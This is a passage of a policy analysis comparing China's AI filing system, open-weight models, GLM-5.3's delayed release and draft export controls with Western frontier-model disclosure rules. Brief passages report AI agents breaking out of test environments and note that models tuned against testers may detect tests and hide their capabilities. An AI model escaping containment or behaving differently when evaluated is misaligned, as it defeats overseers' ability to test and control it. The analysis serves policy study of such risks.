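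| Format | Word files, released in batches | Searchable website |
| Official review | Before launch | None |
| Effect of not registering | The company may not launch the service | None; the public body can still use the tool |

The Chinese list is useful for aggregate counts, which show that Tencent had 33 entries and ByteDance 23, and that generative AI accounts for nearly all the list's growth since mid-2023. But it doesn't show how any system did in its tests or what officials asked a company to change. Companies give officials much more than the six published fields, but the CAC has chosen not to release the rest. Pi and colleagues infer that the system puts oversight and administrative control ahead of public transparency.

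British entries contain far more, but no regulator checks them. In 2022 the Hampshire and Thames Valley police registered a tool to help officers grade the risk of further domestic abuse. The entry describes the tool's data sources and lists 46 risk factors. In it, the police also promised an impact assessment before the tool goes into use. By 2025 they had neither added the assessment nor updated the entry, and readers could learn only from other sources that the project was on hold.

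The comparison shows clearly that one kind of transparency can exist without the other. It is much weaker evidence that Britain is more open than China about advanced AI, because the British register covers only government tools. A government that describes its own software gives away few commercial secrets, and it doesn't have to force anyone else to publish. A British company with a frontier model would have no entry unless a public body used the model, and even then the entry would describe the public body's tool.

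### Why results stay private

The simplest explanation is that filing reports go only to officials. The company writes a short plain-language text for publication, but the self-assessment stays with the CAC. Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, describes a similar arrangement for frontier risks. In an interview summarised by ChinAI, she said that Chinese regulation doesn't require regular red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and relies mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

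California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Chinese companies have no such duty. The Future of Life Institute suggests that Chinese developers may also make fewer voluntary safety commitments partly because they have other ways of dealing with their government.

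Companies that report to officials can still publish their results. The Interim Measures require inspectors to keep trade secrets confidential, but that duty doesn't bind the company itself. Z.ai, for example, published its own hacking test results for GLM-5.3. Even if released, the filing reports would mainly show how often a chatbot avoided forbidden topics. So this explanation accounts well for the closed official files, but not for what companies leave out of their own reports.

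A second reason for secrecy is that testers need the cooperation of the companies they test. CAICT's tests are voluntary, and the institute works with an industry alliance to attract companies. It hasn't explained why most of its results are anonymous, but a company will be more willing to take part if a bad result won't appear under its name.

Dependence on companies also slows the development of testing itself. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes that July's World AI Conference in Shanghai. In it, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the country's most capable evaluator. He notes that it also builds its own models, does research with government support and operates commercially, so it may have to judge its competitors. Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory has legal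 authority to demand models from Alibaba or DeepSeek before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval.

A thorough evaluation requires more access than a chat window gives. Testers may want to examine versions of the model saved at different stages of training, or the activity inside it as it produces an answer. An outside laboratory can get the saved versions only from the developer, and it can see the internal activity only if the developer provides access or publishes the weights.

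But Western testers also depend on developers, and they still publish more. America's CAISI, for example, evaluates new models under voluntary agreements. Chinese testers also don't need permission to download an open-weight model and name it in a report, as the Shanghai laboratory does. Dependence on developers is a good explanation for the lack of testing before release, but it doesn't explain well why testers leave models unnamed when anyone can download them.

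### Why there is less to publish

The other explanations mainly concern why frontier testing in China is at an early stage. One is that regulators put content control first. Alvin Wang Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society, reports that people close to the regulators described "safety" in practice as security and control of information. He says officials pay comparatively little attention to the misuse of AI for weapons. He doesn't name his sources, but their account fits the safety standard, whose list of 31 risks doesn't explicitly mention weapons or loss of control. It also fits the Carnegie Endowment's 2023 description of online content as the CAC's core competency.

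Concordia AI describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. An institution that takes this view will probably spend its testing budget on other things.

The best objection is that priorities are changing. Triolo attended the same conference as Graylin, but his impression was that Chinese thinking on safety had changed greatly in a year. Later evidence partly supports him. CAICT added frontier risks to its benchmark in February, and in September the CAC flagged loss of control and the biological risks of AI, according to a headline in AI Safety in China.

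Testing for a risk comes more slowly than naming it. The Future of Life Institute describes a draft standard from Shanghai for evaluating models that handle text, images, sound and video. The draft lists help with biological weapons, deception and self-replication among a model's possible dangerous capabilities, but its section on what to evaluate covers only cyber risks, such as malicious code, phishing and password cracking.

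Content control therefore explains the late start well, but it explains what officials want now less well. It doesn't explain secrecy at all, because the CAC doesn't publish the results of its content tests either.

The Asia Society puts more weight on divided authority. The CAC controls online services, the industry ministry influences technical standards, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans investment. The science ministry funds research, while the police, the intelligence service and the army each deal with part of the security risk. No single body both specialises in frontier risks and has authority across all these fields. The technical institutes also appear to lack the links with cyber and biosecurity agencies that would let them test models under classified conditions.

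For example, CAICT might be able to test whether a model helps with biological weapons, but security officials would have to decide who may see the questions, and the CAC would have to decide whether a bad result should delay a filing. Each could therefore reasonably expect one of the others to start.

Matt Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* suggests that responsibility is less blurred than this. It names the CAC and its subordinate organisations as the best counterpart for American negotiators in talks on mandatory frontier testing, and the NDRC for broader AI policy. Triolo adds that China often deliberately spreads responsibility for strategic technologies across several institutions, as it has with semiconductors. Authority in the United States is also badly divided, yet CAISI still tests models. Division probably slows China down, but mostly because no one has told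 a particular body to do the work. China's leaders could fix that with a clear order much faster than they could train specialists.

The last explanation is the developers' attitude to safety. Graylin found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules, not as a research priority of their own. If the rules don't require a test of autonomous hacking, such a company has no particular reason to run one, or to publish the result if it does. This could explain some of the secrecy as well as the immaturity. The Future of Life Institute's panel called leaving the matter entirely to the government "complete passivity".

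Several people also told Graylin that American restrictions on computing chips harm safety, because laboratories short of chips are likely to cut corners. Practitioners said that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the leading international ones, and that frontier training still relied largely on foreign hardware accessed through partners abroad.

Testing uses scarce computing power. Z.ai got a better picture of GLM-5.3's hacking skills by raising the time limit for each task from two hours to six. A good tester would also repeat each task several times, on chips that the company could otherwise use to train its next model or serve paying customers.

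There are good reasons to discount the argument about chips, though. The people making it want the restrictions lifted. A chip shortage may reduce the number of tests a company runs, but describing those tests, or admitting that it ran none, takes almost no computing power. And the French company Mistral, which American chip controls on China don't affect, received the same F for risk assessment as the three Chinese companies.

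The claim that companies treat safety only as compliance is also becoming less true. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed the release of the model's weights because of the cyber risk, although the filing rules don't require this. In October, AI Safety in China reported that ByteDance had a new safety department. Two companies are too few to establish a trend, but both are large enough for competitors to notice.

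### What open weights make up for

A defender of Chinese developers could answer that all this matters less in China because outsiders can examine many of the best models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares how countries govern open models, also states that open models enable important research, despite the risks of releasing them.

For a finished, published model, the defender is largely right. A researcher who downloads GLM-5.3 has the exact version others are using, and Z.ai, its developer, can't quietly replace it halfway through a study. She can run the same test a thousand times, or train the model a little further so that it stops refusing and shows what it can do. She can also inspect its internal computations as it runs. Other researchers can repeat her experiment with the same weights, and Z.ai has no say over what she publishes.

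Someone studying a closed American model usually has to send questions through the company's service. The company may filter the answers, change the model or close the account. It may give selected testers much more access, but it sets the conditions. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI let some outside evaluators use a version without the usual safety training, for up to about three weeks at a time and with a limited number of requests. Anyone with enough hardware can study an open model for as long as they like.

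But researchers can learn very little from the weights about how the company made the model. The weights don't come with a list of the training data, and researchers can recover only fragments of that data by questioning the model. This also affects testing. With a list of GLM-5.3's training data, for example, Irregular could have tested the model on code that wasn't in its training data, so that it couldn't rely on memory.

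Weights also can't show what the company knew. If biologists found that a downloaded model gives good advice on growing a pathogen, they couldn't tell whether the developer had run the same test before release and ignored the result, or had never thought to run it. A regulator would want to know whether the failure was one of judgement or procedure.

The weights of one model also show little about the next. A company may use a stronger model internally for months before it publishes anything, and outsiders can't test the model during that time. When the company releases the weights, outside testers get them at the same time as everyone else, including people who want to misuse them. Outside testing of open models is therefore best at finding problems after the developer can no longer fully correct them.

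Some strong Chinese models never become available in this way. According to the newsletter AI Under Heaven, Alibaba kept Qwen-3.7 closed but released the weights of a later version. The newsletter also describes Xi Jinping's promise of "open source and openness" at the Shanghai conference as a broad political slogan that did not guarantee frontier models would stay open. Laboratory leaders told Graylin that the government had not pressed them to close their models. By late October, however, China had new export controls on AI. The controls show that the government is willing to limit what leaves the country, though AI Safety in China judged that they did not mean the end of open weights.

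Open weights therefore let outsiders learn a good deal of what a developer hasn't published about a released model's abilities, but almost nothing about the company's data, decisions and unreleased work. Releasing weights is also a business choice, so a developer that found it more profitable to keep its next model closed could end this scrutiny without breaking any disclosure rule.

### What Western developers leave out

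The leading American companies disclose much more about their tests. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7, for example, describes biological and chemical tests with nine biologists and two chemists, and hacking tests that included 1,507 known vulnerabilities. For DeepSeek's V4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max, the Future of Life Institute wrote "Not Mentioned" under every type of dangerous capability. Z.ai published a hacking score for GLM-5, but presented it as a measure of the model's ability, not its risk. The company also told the institute that it had commissioned no outside safety tests before release.

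Even so, the American reports depend heavily on what companies choose to include. The institute graded nine companies and found no mention of independent experts checking any company's own tests for dangerous capabilities. None of the companies had run a controlled trial to see how much its current flagship model helped people with a dangerous task, although Anthropic had done so for an earlier model. xAI reported no tests of whether its model could speed up AI research.

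Outside evaluators are not fully free to publish their findings either. They need OpenAI's approval to publish results from before a model's release, and OpenAI has the final say on what its own report includes. Google DeepMind likewise decides how to summarise outside findings. OpenAI also said that outsiders finished their tests only after its staff were using the model widely, so the public learned little about the risks during that time.

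The American government keeps some results secret as well. Since April 2024, nuclear security officials have tested in a top-secret setting whether Anthropic's models can help with nuclear weapons, according to the Asia Society. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified test of models' hacking skills and encouraged developers to give the government access up to 30 days before release. As in China, officials may learn things that the public doesn't. But these arrangements, unlike the published requirements for Chinese filings, are meant to examine dangerous capabilities.

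Tests that were once public can also become secret. That same month, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations while the government carried out the order. CAISI's parent institute, NIST, has since published its assessment of GLM-5.3, so the pause either was short or did not cover Chinese models.

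## Could filing be extended to govern frontier models?

Officials already get to try a chatbot before the public can use it. If they also tested it for hacking skills or knowledge of weapons, China might be able to govern frontier models without building a new system. The argument has five premises:

1. The CAC can already stop a launch.
2. Its check before launch could include tests for dangerous capabilities.
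3. The serious risks arise at or after that check.
4. The tests and the testers would be good enough.
5. Officials would delay a strong Chinese model despite the country's industrial goals.

The conclusion depends on all five being true, so it is less certain than any one of them. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But they are linked, because a government determined to delay dangerous models would also pay for better testers, so the odds are probably somewhat better.

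In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai voluntarily held back GLM-5.3 because the model was too good at hacking. An extended filing system would be meant to make developers hold back such models.

### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced the model on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Meanwhile, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, according to the German site KIberblick's *GLM-5.3*.

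Z.ai presented the delay as its own decision, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes it the same way. No published filing rule required the delay, since the rules don't mention publishing weights and a trial with a few chosen partners is hardly a service to the public. Officials often deal with companies through meetings and may have asked for the delay privately, but there is no public evidence that they did.

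Z.ai's model card, also called *GLM-5.3*, gives no results from the two weeks of evaluation with the security partners. Readers can't tell what the partners tried, what Z.ai changed in response, or what result would have made the company wait longer.

The delay did give defenders a head start. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Z.ai alerted organisations to weaknesses in their systems before it released the weights. By the company's count, its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, some in the Linux kernel. Anyone who fixed one of these flaws during the two-week delay was safer, however the model was later used.

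There is less evidence that the delay made the model itself safer. The published version still refused none of Irregular's simulated attacks, and Z.ai had acknowledged in August that it couldn't control how people would modify or use the model after release. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) reports that the licence requires some large hosting companies to pass a security review by Z.ai. That requirement won't stop a criminal from running the model on rented hardware.

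If the CAC had already added a hacking test to filing and required Z.ai to repeat it for new versions, officials would have seen the jump in GLM-5.3's hacking skills and could have kept the model out of Z.ai's public chatbot. But Z.ai could still have uploaded the weights. The CAC would then have blocked only the chatbot version, which Z.ai could monitor and switch off, and anyone could still have downloaded the model and run it outside the company's control.

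### What the check before launch could include

The power to stop a launch is the best-supported part of the argument, given what lawyers told Bit Wise and the long wait for Apple's service. But that power covers only public services in mainland China and doesn't clearly extend to published weights.

Officials could probably add new tests without waiting for a new rule, as they did when they built the stricter filing for generative AI. One of Bit Wise's lawyers said, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." TC260 could add a hacking test to the next version of its safety standard. The Interim Measures already require a 安全 assessment, and the word, which means both "safety" and "security", is broad enough to cover such a test.

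One worry is the workload, because the CAC couldn't give every filing weeks of expert testing. It already relaxed its security assessments of data exports in the spring of 2024, partly because it couldn't keep up with the applications.

But very few of these services would need frontier tests. ChinaTalk (2026), using figures from the research group Epoch AI, counts only four Chinese models since mid-2024 with more than 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, and a rough measure of its size). Even if five times as many models needed the tests, they would be a tiny share of the services on the public list.

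The harder problem is deciding which models to cover. The duty to file depends on a service's audience, so the procedure doesn't distinguish a frontier model from a recipe generator. The CAC would need a threshold based on capability. A formal power to refuse models above that threshold would also require a law or a State Council regulation, because a departmental rule can't create a licence.

### Where the risks arise

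A check before launch is well timed for some risks. A fraudster can't use a model to write malware until he has access to it, and a launch can expand access from 50 engineers in a laboratory to 100 million users. If the developer offers the model only through its own service, officials can test it before launch, and the developer can cut off abusers afterwards.

In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face and a Moonshot model escaped a British test environment. Both incidents happened during security tests, not while the models were serving customers. A launch check would have come too late to prevent accidents like these, and a badly isolated test of hacking skills could cause one. A provincial cyberspace office would need much better facilities than a set of test accounts before it ran such tests.

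GLM-5.3 doesn't fit the argument any better. It became better at hacking during about a month of further training inside Z.ai, when a thief or a careless engineer could already have done damage with it. The weights then reached the public by a route that filing doesn't control.

The conclusion requires the premise that the serious risks arise at or after the check. Officials could make the other four premises true and still have a filing system. They could write a new standard, hire biologists and decide to put safety first. But even a good test doesn't help if the harm comes before it or if the developer can avoid it by uploading the model's weights. Officials could require a check during training or before the weights are released, but that would be a new system, with duties that depend on the model rather than on whether it is offered as a public service.

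An extended filing system could reduce the misuse of models that companies host themselves for the Chinese public. This would be useful because these services have very large numbers of users, but it would not address much of what people mean by frontier risk.

### Whether the tests would work and officials would act on them

Useful testing doesn't have to take long. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai released the weights, and found its hacking skills level with those of an American model from February (CAISI, 2026). A filing review usually takes two to five months, so a similarly skilled team could complete such an assessment without lengthening it. Some Chinese laboratories could probably assemble such a team.

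A deeper difficulty is that companies pass by adjusting the model and trying again. This works reasonably well for forbidden slogans, because a model that stops producing them under many different questions has mostly stopped producing them. It could backfire with hacking or deception, because a model repeatedly tuned against the same testers may learn to behave well only when it is being tested. TC260's framework describes models that detect tests and hide what they can do. Officials would need tests that companies couldn't train against, and would have to treat a failure as information about the model instead of a fault to train away.

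It is also uncertain whether officials would delay a leading Chinese model. DigiChina's *Forum* identifies Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026 as his first known mention of "loss of control" as a risk specific to AI, but doubts that the speech shows the same concern about models with the wrong goals that AI safety researchers abroad have. Officials have also been willing to disrupt large deals. After Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, a Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal.

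The Manus decision kept Chinese technology out of American control, which served China's industrial goals. The delay to Apple's service may have served them too. Neither case shows whether officials would delay a leading Chinese model because of what it could do, and there is no publicly known case of them doing so.

China's incentives mostly favor releasing models openly over delaying them. According to Webster, open models bring China goodwill abroad, business for its cloud companies, and investment and talent for its start-ups. Open release also suits companies that lack the chips to serve every user themselves. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that in November the CAC co-hosted the World Internet Conference, which made open source its key theme. So the regulator that would have to delay a model is also helping to promote open release.

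Officials might accept some tests sooner than others. Graylin and colleagues expect proposals about loss of control to get little support in China, but see more room for cooperation to stop people from using AI for cyberattacks or to make biological and chemical weapons. On that view, a hacking test is the most likely first addition to filing.

### The draft export controls

In October 2026, the commerce and science ministries, rather than the CAC, published a draft rule that does depend on capability. It would revise the catalogue of technologies that Chinese companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six AI technologies that it would ban from export and 17 that would need a licence.

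The licence requirement would cover the core technology of large models, including their weights, source code and architecture. A model would be covered if it met any one of three criteria. The table combines ChinaTalk's account of the criteria with the details in Z.ai's model card.

| Criterion | Chinese models that met it by 20 October 2026 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ calculations in training | None; the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ | Below |
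| At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen3.8 | Below, at about 750 billion |
| Among the world's top ten | Depends on the ranking | Probably meets it for hacking skills |

A model's size is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 completed 105 attacks within two hours and Kimi K3 completed 36, although only Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion parameters. A developer could also design its next model to stay just below that threshold.

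The top-ten criterion is broad enough to cover GLM-5.3, but it is very vague. It refers to public evaluations by mainstream testing organisations and large platforms, in China or abroad, without naming any. A model can qualify on overall performance, specialised skills, number of uses, training efficiency, safety or other measures. Read literally, the criterion could require a company to get a licence because its model was one of the ten safest in the world. This makes little sense as a precaution against misuse, but it would be reasonable if the aim is to keep valuable technology under Chinese control.

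The draft would also control exports based on training data, banning the export of models trained on "core data" and requiring a licence for many of those trained on "important data", two categories in Chinese data law. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the 2-trillion criterion as applying to models trained on important data. Jincheng Tongda & Neal instead treat size and training data as independent criteria; on their reading, a model could need a licence for its size alone.

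Other items deal more directly with misuse. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) reports a proposed ban on exporting AI that writes malicious code and hides it from detection. The ban would apply if the AI meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Some tools that use AI to find software flaws would need a licence. A commerce ministry spokesperson said the controls would help prevent misuse and keep AI under human control.

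The controls have large exemptions. They do not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or published research, or access through an API, app or website, even if the model behind it is restricted. A company in Brazil could therefore keep using a Chinese model over the internet, but the developer would need a licence to send it unpublished weights. One argument for treating the two differently is safety, because a developer can monitor a service and cut off users who abuse it. The difference also keeps foreign customers dependent on Chinese providers, which an opinion article in The Indian Express, *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall*, presents as the better explanation.

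The first upload of a new open-weight model would presumably count as an export, because its weights aren't public until then. The ministry has promised simpler procedures for open-source AI, such as automatic licences. If GLM-5.3 had come under these rules, Z.ai would probably have received such a licence without any test of the model's hacking ability. The government could later make these licences slower or harder to get, though.

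One part of the October announcement is already in force. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control. DeepSeek and MiniMax did so within a week, according to an account linked to state television. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) called it approval, while 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) called it registration. It is also unclear whether filing amounts to approval or registration. MiniMax's registration also covers some unreleased models, which officials seem unlikely to have tested for dangerous capabilities in a few days.

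The consultation closed on 15 November, and China does not seem to have published a final catalogue by early December. Ding and Anderson still called the rules a draft on 17 November. On 20 November, Akin wrote that the list of technologies and the activities that companies must register both remained unsettled. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, also describes the changes as proposed, but it seems to have been written before the deadline. Registration continues until a revised catalogue takes effect.

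Several companies became more cautious that autumn. Alibaba presented its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release. Moonshot removed data about hacking from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. The model still did better than its predecessor.

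The draft may not have caused all of this. Moonshot announced its precautions about a week after the ministries published the draft, far too little time to retrain a model of that size. The company could have anticipated the rules, since officials had been consulting the industry for months. It could also have been responding to the summer's hacking incidents or to Z.ai's example. The draft also gave companies a reason to publish weights quickly, because weights that were already public when the rules took effect would be exempt.

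Export control has a clear advantage over filing because it can require a company to come to the government before it uploads weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that such controls work only when applied at the right points, because developers lose control once the weights are public. The registration form covers the recipient, the use and the level of secrecy. Adding a capability test at that stage would address the GLM-5.3 problem better than a test at filing, but it would do nothing about a dangerous model that stays in China.

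### Draft laws and safety policies

A national AI law, which several groups of Chinese scholars have proposed, could cover models that never leave the developer's computers. In early 2026, scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences outlined version 4.0 of their model law. According to Concordia AI, it would require developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models) to monitor and assess extreme risks throughout a model's life and take technical measures against loss of control. The same duties would apply to agents. Under such a law, Z.ai would have had to assess GLM-5.3 during the month when its hacking skills were growing, whether or not the company planned a public service.

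A group around the China University of Political Science and Law has called for technical safety standards for frontier AI, warning systems and accountability for extreme risks. In April, scholars at Nanjing University added a third proposal, a short "basic law" of general principles that more detailed rules would fill in. Some people now contribute to both of the older projects, and Concordia AI thinks the two may be converging.

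None of these proposals is a government bill. Concordia AI found it unclear whether or when China would pass a comprehensive AI law, and the Academy's scholars had published only an outline of their new version. The proposals are better evidence of what Chinese legal experts worry about than of what companies will have to do. They matter for filing mainly because a law could create things the CAC can't, including a real licence and duties that begin before a public launch.

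Two scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, have proposed a permanent centre to assess the risks of open-weight models, with members from industry, safety research and the regulators. It would sort models into three levels, based on how capable they are and how widely they could spread. The scholars saw no urgent need to regulate open models yet, but warned that a jump in capability could change this quickly. GLM-5.3 came out a few months later. Cheung and Wang think the government may adopt some form of tiered governance for open weights.

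Zhang, Kodama and colleagues instead propose making frontier safety policies part of China's preparations for AI emergencies. In such a policy, a developer sets out in advance which capabilities would be too dangerous, how it will test for them and what it will do if a model has them. Z.ai decided to wait after it saw GLM-5.3's scores. Under such a policy, it would have specified before training which score would be worrying and committed to a response.

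This would fill a gap in the existing emergency guidance, which, according to AI Safety in China, refers to frontier risks only briefly. It also suits risks that arise before launch, because the company tests the model during development. But the developer chooses its own limits, so it could set a threshold that its next model was sure to stay below, or raise the threshold when a competitor caught up. Officials would have to review the policies and check that companies followed them, which requires much of the same expertise as testing the models.

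California and the European Union regulate frontier developers mainly by requiring them to assess and disclose risks, and neither requires official acceptance before launch. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same threshold as in the Chinese export draft. Large developers must publish a safety framework and a summary of their risk assessments, and report to the state on catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must notify the Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Chinese filing can block a launch, which disclosure alone cannot do, but it doesn't cover the period when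 a company uses a model only internally, as California's reporting duty does. Compute thresholds also leave gaps, and GLM-5.3 fell below California's.
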